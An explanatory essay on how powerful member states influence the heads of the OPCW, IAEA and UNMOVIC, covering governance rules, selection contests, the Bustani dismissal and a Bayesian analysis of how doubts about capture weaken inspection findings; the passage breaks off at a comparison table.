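# Political independence of inspectorate heads from powerful member states

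## What the head of an inspectorate does and whom the head answers to

An international inspectorate visits sites and analyses data to check whether states are complying with an arms-control treaty or a demand of the UN Security Council. Its executive head, usually called the Director-General, runs the permanent staff (the secretariat) and answers for its reports. Governments set up inspectorates because they want to know what other states are doing and do not trust their rivals' own accounts. But the same governments also choose the head, pay the staff and decide how to respond to the findings, and the most powerful have sometimes used these powers against heads whose work they disliked.

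### The three bodies

The sharpest disputes of this kind have involved three inspectorates. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that outlaws chemical weapons and requires their destruction. The OPCW routinely inspects members' chemical weapons activities, monitors their chemical industries and, at one member's request, carries out a short-notice inspection anywhere in another (Brugger, 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

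Under its 1956 Statute, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna both promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and applies safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether civilian nuclear material has been diverted to military use.

The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 solely to verify the disarmament of Iraq. UNMOVIC covered the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA remained responsible for the nuclear programme. The resolution, reproduced in full in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, entitled UNMOVIC's inspectors to "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or official they wished to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, by contrast, obliges the OPCW to work "in the least intrusive manner possible"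 that still does the job. UNMOVIC's political support was weaker than its legal powers. Of the Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a decision, only the United States and Britain voted for the resolution; Russia, China and France abstained.

The OPCW and the IAEA have the same three layers. All members meet once a year in a conference, where each has one vote. Between those meetings, a smaller governing council of member states supervises the secretariat, which carries out the inspections. UNMOVIC had no conference and answered directly to the Security Council.

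| | OPCW | IAEA | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Executive Council, 41 states | Board of Governors, 35 states | Security Council, 15 states |
| Usual vote there on matters of substance | Two-thirds of all its members | Majority of those present and voting | Nine votes and no veto |
| Who appoints the head | Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Board, with the Conference's approval | UN Secretary-General, with the Council's approval |
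| Term | Four years, renewable once | Four years, with no limit on renewals in the Statute | None stated |
| Who pays | All members, on an adjusted UN scale | All members, on a scale that the Conference fixes | Iraq |

Member states have equal votes in the conference, but some have a better chance of a seat on the smaller governing body. Each year the outgoing IAEA Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology for the next Board, along with the most advanced state in any region those ten leave out, and the Conference elects only the other 22. At the OPCW, each region fills part of its Executive Council quota with the states that have the largest chemical industries. The two OPCW bodies also treat abstentions differently. A decision in the Council needs 28 of the 41 members, however many attend, so an abstention has the effect of a no, while the Conference counts only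 yes and no votes. Brugger reported that in 2002 an OPCW Director-General survived a vote in the Council and then lost one in the Conference.

The head of an inspectorate reports facts, and the member states decide what follows from them. In July 2026, for example, the OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights, which they had suspended in 2021 over chemical attacks under Bashar al-Assad (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had no vote on the decision. Her role was to tell the annual Conference in November that her teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Assad's undeclared stocks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

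### One inspection from request to publication

On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone. His commander fired at it. The men who went to put out the fire where the drone fell saw two gas grenades beside the wreck. Ukrainian investigators collected samples the next day, and Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine them. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) documents nearly every step after that. A visit requested by the state itself is a much gentler procedure than a short-notice inspection of an unwilling state, but the head's decisions are easy to identify in the report.

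The Director-General, then Fernando Arias, sent a team and issued its mandate. The Convention requires the secretariat to give members technical help, so he had little room to refuse, but he decided the terms of the mandate.

The team went to Ukraine twice. It received seven samples (two grenade shells, two lots of soil, two of vegetation and the remains of the drone), checked the metadata of photographs and videos, and interviewed six people with only an interpreter present. Because Ukrainian investigators had gathered all the samples, the team could vouch for their origin only by comparing seals, recordings, paperwork and testimony. It judged that the Ukrainian procedures were in line with international standards overall. It noted that the photographs showed a second fuse-like object on the ground, which the investigators had not collected.

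Arias then chose two laboratories from the OPCW's network, and each analysed its share of the samples separately. Both found CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, in one grenade and in the vegetation beside it. In the other grenade, which had burned, both found breakdown products of CS, but only one found CS itself, at a very low level. Only one laboratory reported CS in the soil next to the burned grenade, in a control sample of soil from about 15 metres away, and on the frame of the drone.

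The team reported each of these differences in its results but left most of them out of its conclusions. It concluded that the control soil and the drone frame "contained CS at very low levels", and that the two grenades contained CS "and/or its precursors and degradation products". The conclusions give a slightly firmer picture than the results. Neither version is false, and the main finding does not depend on the difference. But somebody had to decide how to present a result that only one of the two laboratories reported, and nobody in the secretariat ranks above the Director-General. The Director-General would also have the final say if scientists disagreed about something more serious.

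The secretariat treats such wording as part of the official record. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) issued a formal correction to one phrase in its previous report on Ukraine, which had named only a breakdown product although a laboratory had found CS in a soil sample.

In the June report, the team established where the samples came from and what they contained but, as The Sun Malaysia noted, blamed neither Russia nor Ukraine. The OPCW had also named no culprit after an earlier visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Arias called the repeated discovery of such grenades near the front "deeply concerning". Ukraine (2025) went further in a July statement to the Executive Council, saying, citing its own authorities, that Russian enterprises make the grenades.

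The head also did not decide whether to publish the report. Ukraine's delegation received it on 20 June 2025 and that day asked the secretariat to declassify it, send it to all members and put it on the OPCW's website.

Britain had done much the same in 2018, after the nerve-agent poisoning in the English city of Salisbury. That case also shows the head's most exposed task, which is briefing governments that may be on opposite sides of the accusation. The Director-General updated the Executive Council on 4 April and addressed it again after four laboratories had delivered their results. By then the secretariat had sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all other member states (OPCW, 2018). He had to persuade the Council that the work was the secretariat's own. The OPCW declared that no member state had taken part in the technical work. It told the Council that a British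 expert had watched the laboratory split the samples and that Britain had kept one portion of each, but it withheld the names of the team from every state except Britain, which hosted it.

At the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report on to the Board. The Director General supplies the facts and the wording, but the governments on the Board vote on whether they legally amount to non-compliance. The Board then informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

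The resolution required UNMOVIC's Executive Chairman to report every three months (United Nations, 1999). He consulted a College of Commissioners, a panel of expert advisers, before each report, which then went to the Council through the Secretary-General. The resolution also allowed the Council to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. Had the Council done so, a report from either UNMOVIC's chairman or the IAEA's head that Iraq was no longer cooperating would have ended the suspension on the fifth working day, unless the Council decided otherwise. Such a report could have had more direct force than anything that came out of The Hague or Vienna. Any permanent member could have vetoed a decision to continue the suspension, so one report and one veto would have been enough to restore the sanctions. This gave several governments a strong interest in how the reports were worded.

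### Independence of the person and of the findings

When people call an inspectorate independent, they may mean its head or its findings. The head's independence depends on who appoints them, how long the term lasts, and who can end it early and on what grounds. The independence of the findings depends on whether inspectors can get the evidence, who settles the wording, and who decides on publication. The two affect each other, since a head who fears losing the job may soften a finding, but one can exist without the other.

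In April 2002 the OPCW's members, at the initiative of the United States, voted to remove José Bustani, the organisation's first Director-General, three years before his term was due to end. According to Brugger, the US charges concerned money, his management style and his efforts to give the organisation a role in Iraq. None concerned a false or mistaken inspection result; the closest was an accusation that he had threatened five states with punitive inspections. His deputy took over. The vote showed that the Director-General had very little protection, but it did not change the rules under which inspectors took samples and wrote reports, so their findings remained formally protected.

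A head can also be secure in office but lack control over the findings. The secretariat wrote reports for Ukraine and Britain, and each government decided whether the other members would see its report. A government that disliked the result could presumably have kept it private. A longer term or a stronger contract for the Director-General would not change this. Similarly, in Vienna, even a head whom nobody could dismiss would have to leave the verdict on non-compliance to the Board.

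### Answering to governments without obeying any of them

The rules of all three bodies forbid the head to take instructions from a government, but all three heads answer to organs in which only governments sit. The IAEA Statute is the most explicit example. It places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, but also bars the Director General from taking instructions from any source outside the Agency. On paper the clauses are compatible because the Board is part of the Agency, so the governors may direct the head by a collective vote, but no single governor may do so. In practice this distinction matters less when one government can assemble the majority.

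There are good reasons for this supervision. Inspectors learn secrets inside weapons plants and commercial factories, and few states would admit people who answered to nobody. Somebody must also be able to deal with a head who wastes money or abuses the right to inspect. But a state can use the same procedure whether it objects to the head's management or to an unwelcome finding, and outsiders may not be able to tell which objection is behind it. Bustani challenged his dismissal before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears the OPCW's employment disputes. According to the Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the OPCW replied that the decision was political and that the Tribunal therefore could not review it.

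A head may also want governments' support for a later post. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, was seeking to become UN Secretary-General by June 2026, when Steiner's *Von Wien nach New York?* (2026) profiled him in a Viennese newspaper. In mid-November he was still in office and optimistic about his candidacy, according to Sputnik Arabic's *غروسي يعلن تفاؤله بشأن ترشيحه لمنصب الأمين العام للأمم المتحدة* (2026). Each permanent member of the Security Council can block a candidate for that post. Two of them opposed even the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan, in the sixth poll in October, according to Massoud's *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Council had still not chosen anyone. For months, then, the official responsible for reporting on Iran's nuclear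 programme needed Washington, Moscow and Beijing not to block his candidacy. Rules on tenure or removal would not have prevented this conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that he distorted a finding.

A state that wants to influence an inspectorate can back a pliable candidate for its head or block a strong one. Later it can oppose the head's renewal or gather votes to remove him mid-term. It can also use its funding as pressure. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget in 2002 and, an OPCW official told Brugger, hinted that it would withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (October 2026) warned of the damage from a halt in American funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Some governments publicly attack the head's competence or honesty. Others obstruct inspections by refusing access, holding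 back intelligence that inspectors need, or letting a mandate run out. If the mandate comes from the Security Council, a permanent member can end it by vetoing its renewal. Before taking any of these steps, a state can let the head know how it views his chances for the next job. After the inspectorate publishes its findings, a state can still dispute the samples, the witnesses and the methods.

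## How doubts about a head's independence weaken the findings

A state that gains control of an inspectorate gets the reports it wants, but other governments then have less reason to believe them. A great power can accuse a rival of breaking a treaty on its own, but it turns to an inspectorate because outsiders discount the word of an interested party. The inspectorate's report persuades them only if the inspectorate could have reached a different conclusion. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to measure how much less persuasive a report becomes when people doubt the head's independence.

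### A worked example

Suppose one state accuses another of a violation, and other governments think there is a 10 per cent chance that the accusation is true. An honest inspectorate reports 80 per cent of real violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of clean cases. In 1,000 such disputes, it would correctly report 80 of the 100 violations and wrongly report 45 of the 900 clean cases. Of its 125 reports, 80 would be right, so a report raises the chance of a violation from 10 to 64 per cent.

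Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the head is captured, meaning that the head reports a violation whenever the accusing state wants one, whatever the evidence shows. In 1,000 disputes, an honest head again makes 125 reports of a violation, 80 of them right. In another 1,000 disputes, a captured head makes 1,000 reports, 100 of them right. Of the 1,125 reports in total, only 180, or 16 per cent, are right. For an outsider who cannot tell the two heads apart, a report therefore raises the chance of a violation only to 16 per cent, even if the head in office is honest.

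If *c* is the chance of capture, the head reports a violation with probability 0.8(1 − *c*) + *c* when there is one and 0.05(1 − *c*) + *c* when there is none. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Chance of capture | Chance of a violation after a report of "violation" | Chance of a violation after a report of "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 48% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 39% | 2.3% |
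| 25% | 25% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 10% | No such report |

The first doubts about a head's independence do the most damage because an honest inspectorate seldom raises a false alarm. Even a 5 per cent chance of capture almost doubles the rate of false alarms that outsiders should expect. A government that votes for sanctions only when it thinks a violation is more likely than not would stop acting on the report once it put the chance of capture above about 4 per cent.

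A head captured by a state that wants a violation found never reports "no violation", so such a report must come from an honest head and keeps its full weight. An honest head issues 875 of these reports in 1,000 disputes and is wrong in 20 of them, or 2.3 per cent. If people suspect instead that the head works for the accused state, the effect is reversed. A report of a violation still means a 64 per cent chance that one occurred, but at even odds of capture, a report of "no violation" lowers the chance only from 10 to 6.4 per cent. Two camps with opposite suspicions can therefore reasonably disagree about the same report.

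An accused state only needs others to doubt the report, and it can create that doubt by attacking the head's reputation, without influencing the head. The accusing state needs others to believe the report, so it may damage its own case if it forces out an independent head, since outsiders will wonder what the successor had to promise to get the job.

The example is crude, since a subtler captured head would bias the findings only in doubtful cases. That bias would be harder to detect but would reduce the value of the average report less. Outsiders also rely less on the head's word when they can check the evidence themselves, for instance by comparing results from two laboratories.

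### What the formal models assume and find

The worked example fixes the method of inspection. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) lets the interested party choose the method too. In its main illustration, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The bank follows the announced method with probability χ; otherwise the leader dictates the result. The firm starts with even odds that the economy is good. After seeing the report, it invests 2 if it puts the chance of a good economy at three-quarters or more, nothing if it puts it below one-quarter, and 1 in between.

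With a fully independent bank (χ = 1), the leader can obtain an average investment of 1.5. At χ = 2/3, the leader does best with a method that fully reveals the truth, and the average is 1.33. Just below two-thirds, no method can bring the firm to the three-quarters it requires, and investment falls to 1, the same as with no report. Governments that vote yes or no on sanctions have similar thresholds, so an accuser could lose the whole benefit of a report if trust in the inspectorate falls slightly.

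In the same model, some suspicion can help. The firm earns more with the weaker bank (1/3 on average, against 1/4) because the leader has to order a more revealing report to be believed. By analogy, an accuser suspected of having influence may have to accept stricter and more open inspections. But this works only while enough trust remains for a stricter method to make a difference.

Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, asks why a state strong enough to act alone would submit to an international organisation. He assumes that foreign leaders understand the likely effects of a military intervention but are unsure of the powerful state's intentions, while foreign publics know little about either and look for a simple way to judge the intervention. He defines an organisation as neutral if its members have diverse interests that represent those of the wider world. An organisation's approval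 is most informative when its middle member wants a policy close to the one that the middle member of the international community wants and far from the one that the powerful state wants. Approval from a coalition of like-minded allies tells outsiders very little, because the coalition's middle member wants nearly the same policy as the powerful state.

Thompson finds that the powerful state gains support by accepting scrutiny, delay, the effort of bargaining and limits on its freedom. A state with aggressive aims would not accept these burdens, so accepting them reassures foreign leaders, and the organisation's approval helps those leaders persuade their own voters. His main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which the United States went to the Security Council at every stage and almost forty countries sent personnel. He also cites a poll from January 2003 in which two-thirds of Canadians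 said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. The poll does not show why they trusted the UN, and Thompson's theory concerns councils of states, not the heads of inspectorates. But the poll does suggest that an accuser can gain much from a source it does not control.

*A Servant of Two Masters* (Johns 2007) models two policymakers who must bargain over a policy and an international bureaucrat who knows better than they do what each policy would lead to. The bureaucrat can freely send public messages that nobody can verify. When both policymakers have to abide by the bargain, they do best with a moderate bureaucrat. When at least one can walk away and act alone, as a great power usually can from the Security Council, a biased bureaucrat can be the better choice. Johns illustrates the results with the UN inspections in Iraq from 1991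 to 2003.

Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that bias can help a mediator. A mediator who cares only about peace would tell each side that its opponent is ready to fight, whether or not this were true, so neither side has reason to believe the mediator. A mediator who favours one side can convince that side that it needs to make a concession. The all-clear in the worked example is also persuasive because it goes against the suspected bias. But an inspectorate also has to convince people when its findings suit one side, and a head known to favour that side cannot do this. Johns's result does not justify capture either, because a biased bureaucrat in that model still decides what to report, whereas a captured head reports what the captor wants.

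*International Organizations as Policy Advisors* (Fang and Stone 2012) examines how an organisation can make people believe a warning that it would be expected to give anyway. In the model, θ is 1 if there is a crisis and 0 if there is none, and the two are equally likely. The organisation receives a signal that is right with probability α and sends the government a message. The government then sets a policy *x* between 0 and 1, or hands the decision to a domestic expert, whose own signal is right with a higher probability β. The organisation and the government both want *x* to match θ, but changing policy also reduces the government's utility by *kx*.

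The message matters only when *k* is neither very low nor very high. If the expert shares the organisation's aims, the organisation wants the expert in charge whatever its signal. It would therefore always warn of a crisis, so the government ignores the warning. If the expert is very likely to favour drastic action regardless of the facts, a false warning would lead to a policy that the organisation considers excessive. The organisation then warns only when its signal points to a crisis, and the government can believe it. An expert who may always prefer the status quo does not deter false warnings in this way.

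Fang and Stone had epidemics, climate change and financial crises in mind, so their result applies to weapons inspectors only by analogy. If a powerful state is already eager for war, a head who wants disarmament but not an unnecessary war has a strong reason to avoid a false alarm. That should make the head's report of a violation more credible, unless that state controls the head.

### The case for keeping a head under control

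Independence does not make an inspectorate accurate. Even the honest inspectorate in the worked example is wrong in 36 per cent of its reports of a violation, and an error by a trusted head is more dangerous than one by a head whom nobody believes. A government with better information could reasonably want to stop a trusted head's report before it led to sanctions or war. If the report were wrong, governments and their citizens, who did not elect the head, would suffer most of the harm.

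A head can also have ambitions for the organisation that its members do not share, or run it badly. The American charges against Bustani included both. Fang and Stone criticise earlier models for assuming that international organisations give honest technical advice, since an organisation with its own aims may have reason to mislead. *What International Bureaucrats Really Want* (Ege, 2020) reviews 39 articles and finds that researchers mostly portray international officials as responsible and less self-serving than economic theory would predict. This is somewhat reassuring about officials in general, but it does not justify leaving any particular head unsupervised.

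The most practical argument for control is that national intelligence agencies will not give leads to a head they distrust. Acton (2014) writes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that inspectorates have the legitimacy to enter a site, while the agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme. Inspectors therefore need the agencies' leads.

If a state publishes such evidence, the violator may discover the source and shut it off. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* cites the Cuban missile crisis, after which the CIA director concluded that public disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. If the state publishes only its conclusion, others may suspect manipulation. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, and kept them to itself. An inspectorate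 that can keep secrets offers a way to avoid both problems, because its staff can examine the raw material, compare it with other evidence and publish a conclusion without exposing the source.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested this idea with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that better protection of secrets at the agency led states to share more intelligence and led to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Losing that cooperation would weaken an inspectorate's findings. If an honest inspectorate in the worked example lost half its detections for lack of leads, a report of a violation would raise the chance of a violation only to 47 per cent, and an all-clear would leave it at 6.6 per cent instead of 2.3. This would weaken reports of a violation about as much as a 5 per cent suspicion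 of capture, and would weaken all-clears more than any suspicion that the head favours the accuser.

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson argue that an organisation needs both a secure system for secrets and a reputation for unbiased assessment. Without that reputation, its conclusion is no more convincing than the claim of the state that supplied the intelligence. Their theory therefore does not support choosing a head who obeys the states with the best intelligence. They also expect states to share evidence about rivals and withhold evidence about friends, so even an honest inspectorate may find violations mainly among the rivals of states with large intelligence services.

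Other states have noticed the danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), critics of the IAEA's plans to use more outside information saw them as a way for Western countries to spy on weaker ones. A passage quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* called for the IAEA's Board to regulate how states supply intelligence, because the agency could otherwise lose its independence. When Richard Butler left UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor in Iraq, in 1999, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999) observed that a series of crises had drawn attention away from Iraq's non-compliance.

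### Accountability and control of findings

Before the Iraq war, when the inspectors would not report what Washington wanted, some American critics called them incompetent, biased or corrupt. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, replies that the inspectors worked for the Security Council as a whole, so resisting one member was not disobedience. On this view, a head is accountable when the whole membership can examine the head's conduct under rules it has agreed to. A state controls the findings when it can change, delay or suppress a particular conclusion.

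Most arguments for government control of inspectorate heads are really arguments for accountability. The risk of error justifies independent scientific review, duplicate analysis and published corrections, but governments have no special skill in interpreting laboratory results, and those with the most at stake have a motive to misread them. Poor management justifies audits and, in serious cases, dismissal. *Effective Leadership in International Organizations* (2015) compares practice in 11 organisations and lists performance management, ethical standards and independent evaluation among the areas where they could learn from one another. None of these measures requires governments to approve findings. The head's lack of a democratic mandate is a good reason for member states to decide what inspectors may investigate and how to respond to violations, but not for them to decide what the facts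 are.

The need for secrecy justifies some control over what an inspectorate publishes. A state that has supplied an intercepted telephone call can fairly insist that the report not reveal how it got the recording, and an inspected state can ask for the removal of industrial secrets or weapon designs. But states can use the same right to hide an unwelcome result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) analyses experts who commit to one experiment but can run others in private, as drug companies can after a medicine is approved. Doctors and patients who suspect that a company has withheld bad results discount the good ones. An inspectorate can reduce this suspicion by announcing its tests in advance and accounting for every result, with the sensitive details removed. It cannot do so if the state that requested the inspection is allowed to keep the whole report private.

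Member states also have a stronger claim to intervene when a report has automatic consequences, as a report of Iraqi non-cooperation would have had under the resolution that created UNMOVIC. But they can postpone the consequences without changing the finding.

Even legitimate supervision can make findings less credible if it is badly timed. If a government first complains about a head's spending a week after an unwelcome report, outsiders who suspect retaliation will think capture more likely when they read the next report, whoever signs it. Audits and performance reviews at fixed dates arouse less suspicion, because no government can time them to follow a finding.

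## How heads are chosen and how great powers shape the choice

Governments run every stage of the selection, so doubts about a head's loyalty can begin before the head issues any reports. Candidates at the IAEA and the OPCW need a government's nomination. The inspectorates differ in how many governments it takes to block a candidate. Any permanent member can do so alone in the Security Council, while it takes about a dozen governments at the IAEA or the OPCW.

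### The Security Council picks a head for Iraq

Resolution 1284, as reproduced by the Arms Control Association, gave the UN Secretary-General 30 days to appoint UNMOVIC's Executive Chairman, "subject to the approval of the Council".

Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, went through 25 names without finding one that the Council could agree on. On 17 January 2000, a day after the deadline, he nominated Rolf Ekéus, whom he thought best for the job. Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, had led UNSCOM, the previous inspectorate in Iraq, from 1991 to 1997. Russia, China and France objected, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Says 'No' to Ekeus*. China's ambassador suggested that someone from a developing country might have a better chance of persuading Iraq to cooperate. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said only that his country could not agree. Iraq's deputy prime minister called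 Ekéus "old wine in a new bottle" (McMahon 2000). American officials complained that the objectors were giving Iraq a veto and kept supporting Ekéus until at least 24 January.

The Council never voted on Ekéus. In *Letter Dated 26 January 2000 from the Secretary-General*, Annan (2000) wrote that all members held Ekéus in the highest esteem but that there was "no consensus on his nomination", and recommended another Swede, Hans Blix. The Council approved Blix the next day and he started work on 1 March, according to UNMOVIC's *Executive Chairman*.

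Ekéus's main handicap was that he had led UNSCOM, and the three objectors wanted a clean break from it. Under him UNSCOM had found and destroyed most of the banned weapons it dealt with in Iraq. Blix had a more mixed record. He had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, and before the Gulf War its annual inspections had missed a crash programme to build an Iraqi bomb. The United States nevertheless called him "an excellent choice".

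### Two-thirds of the votes at the IAEA

The IAEA's Board first looks for a candidate everyone can accept, sometimes using non-binding straw polls. If that fails, it votes by secret ballot. *IAEA/DG* (2009), a March 2009 cable from the US Mission in Vienna that later leaked, describes the procedure. When there are more than two candidates, the one with the fewest votes drops out after each round. The last two then compete in up to three ballots. If neither wins two-thirds, a simple majority picks a "leading candidate", on whom the Board votes yes or no. If that candidate fails, the Board votes on the other in the same way, and if both fail, it calls for new nominations. The Board must then formally appoint the winner in open session, and the General Conference must approve the appointment.

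The Board went through almost all of this in 2009, when it chose a successor to Mohamed ElBaradei. The United States and most developed countries supported Yukiya Amano of Japan, while Abdul Minty of South Africa drew support mainly from the developing world. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Washington preferred Amano because it thought he was less likely to soften reports on Iran and expected him to be less divisive in the long run. The table combines counts from the cables, the IAEA (2009) and World Nuclear News' *Voting begins for next IAEA chief* (2009).

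| Ballot in 2009 | Amano | Minty | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March, first ballot | 21 | 14 | |
| 26 March, second and third ballots | 20 | 15 | |
| 27 March, choice of leading candidate | 23 | 12 | |
| 27 March, yes or no on Amano | 22 yes, 12 no | | 1 abstention |
| 27 March, yes or no on Minty | | 15 yes, 19 no | 1 abstention |
| 9 June, straw poll with three new candidates | 20 | 11 | Echávarri (Spain) 4 |
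| 2 July, first ballot | 20 | 10 | Echávarri 5 |
| 2 July, next four ballots | 23 | 12 | |
| 2 July, yes or no on Amano | 23 yes, 11 no | | 1 abstention |

If all 35 governors vote, a candidate needs 24 votes. Abstentions do not count, so 23 votes are enough if one governor abstains. Amano had 22 out of 34 in March and 23 out of 34 in July. He won because one of Minty's supporters abstained in the last ballot.

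In the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG Race* (2009), American diplomats reckoned that Russia and Spain had switched to Minty after the Spanish candidate went out, as "a tactical vote to block Amano's election". The United States worked hard for Amano. A week later, according to the mission's *IAEA/DG* (2009), he twice credited American influence for Argentina's abstention. Argentina had told France in March that it would vote against him out of solidarity with other developing countries.

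These accounts of who voted how are informed guesses, because the ballot was secret. The secrecy also gave smaller states some protection, since a government could promise its vote to a powerful ally and then cast it for someone else. Before one March vote, Japan had pledges from about 24 governments, roughly the same commitments as before the previous day's disappointing ballots, and Amano concluded that "some are lying". Even after July, Japan could name with certainty only ten of the twelve states that had voted for Minty.

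### What Amano told the Americans

In September 2009, after his selection but before he took office, Amano met the American ambassador. The ambassador reported in the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009) that Amano had thanked the United States for its support and described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. Amano added that he would have to make concessions to the G-77, the main group of developing countries, which "correctly required him to be fair-minded and independent".

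The quotation is damaging, but it is an ambassador's paraphrase of a private conversation, and Amano had good reason to please his most important backer. He also told the Americans that he would be a neutral party to Iran's safeguards agreement and would limit himself strictly to verification. He did not keep all his campaign promises, since he had pledged not to seek a third term but accepted one from the Board in 2017.

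A less famous passage in the same cable bears more directly on findings. Amano had asked the deputy in charge of safeguards whether the agency needed to change the way it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria. Any new head might ask that, but Amano told a White House official about it, months before his first reports on both countries. Neither exchange proves that he altered a finding for Washington. Once WikiLeaks published the cable in late 2010, however, it could strengthen existing suspicions of capture. Amano replied, in remarks carried by Fox News, that his investigation of Iran was factual and objective, and declined to comment on the cable itself.

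### The contest of 2019

Amano died in office in July 2019. Cornel Feruta of Romania became acting head and also ran for the permanent post, so for some months the person running the inspectorate was seeking its members' votes. His main rival was Rafael Grossi of Argentina. Washington never formally declared a preference, but the Buenos Aires Times reported that the US energy secretary had publicly said Grossi "sounds like a perfect candidate". Diplomats told Reuters that Grossi had secured the support of the United States and Brazil (*Argentina's Grossi takes lead in race to head U.N. atomic watchdog*, 2019).

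In the first formal ballot, Grossi had 15 votes, Feruta 14 and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso 5. With Zerbo out of the race, Feruta led by 17 to 16 (IAEA, 2019). Grossi then moved ahead by 20 to 14 and won the next ballot by 24 to 10, with one abstention (Webb and Kimball, 2019). American support may explain the eight votes he gained after trailing, but the ballots were secret and other explanations fit the numbers equally well, such as some governors wanting to end the deadlock.

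### The search for consensus at the OPCW

The OPCW's Executive Council could settle its recommendation by a two-thirds vote, but it prefers to poll informally until only one candidate is left.

After the Conference dismissed Bustani on 22 April 2002, the Council had only until 10 June to recommend a successor. No favourite emerged, and at the end of May the Council appealed for more names, "in particular" from developing countries, and set a new deadline of 24 June. Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) also reprinted a statement that the US representative, Donald Mahley, made to the Conference the day after the dismissal. He said a Director-General should have vision and "reasonable managerial freedom" but must not "push the boundaries" or surprise the member states. The deputy, John Gee of Australia, ran the organisation for three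 months until the members chose Rogelio Pfirter, a former Argentine foreign ministry official, on 25 July. The State Department said that day that Pfirter would "do an excellent job", according to Gordon's *New OPCW Head Appointed* (2002).

Pfirter's successor was chosen in a better-prepared contest in 2009. Seven candidates ran, including the British diplomat John Freeman. The Council's Mexican chairman asked members to rank the candidates and gave points for each preference. Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey led from the start. In the fourth poll, members were asked for three preferences among the four remaining candidates. *CWC* (US Embassy in The Hague, 2009) reports that 17 members left out the Algerian, 12 left out Freeman, 12 left out the German, and none left out Üzümcü. Fourteen of the 41 members could have blocked a candidate in a formal vote, so the Algerian was over the limit and Freeman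 and the German were close to it. Britain had sent a junior minister to campaign for Freeman, but withdrew Freeman's candidacy the day after the poll. The last two rivals withdrew a day later, and the Council recommended Üzümcü by acclamation.

The 2025 contest followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The Council's chairman, a German ambassador, invited nominations in March. By 16 May, eleven governments had each nominated a candidate, and none of these governments was a permanent member of the Security Council. Ten of the candidates held the rank of ambassador. In June the candidates met each of the five regional groups, and on 7 July each had about 35 minutes before the Council, with one question from each group. OPCW's *Report on the Current Status of the Process of the Appointment* (2025) shows that the secretariat arranged to send them the questions three days in advance.

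The first straw poll took place on 15 September. Ghana's candidate withdrew the next day, and by 19 September Romania, Hungary, Botswana, Costa Rica and Tunisia had also withdrawn. Ecuador followed on 1 October, Nigeria on 7 October, Estonia on 8 October and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 9 October, the day of the tenth poll. Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland was then the only candidate left. OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) lists these dates but no vote totals, whereas the IAEA announced its counts in 2019. The Conference appointed Dallafior on 27 November, and its chairman noted no objections, according to Xinhua's *Sabrina Dallafior appointed as next OPCW director-general* (2025).

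Russia attended the Council's session only as an observer and had no vote there. It could have objected in the Conference, but it would have needed a third of the votes cast to defeat her. Seven years earlier, Russia had asked for written election rules with regional rotation and a commission drawn from all regional groups to oversee the process (TASS). Rotation would spread the post more fairly, but it would also reduce the number of possible candidates in any given year and make it easier to predict, and so to influence, who they would be.

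### Three rules compared

| | Formal veto (UNMOVIC) | Two-thirds of votes cast (IAEA) | Consensus, with a vote in reserve (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
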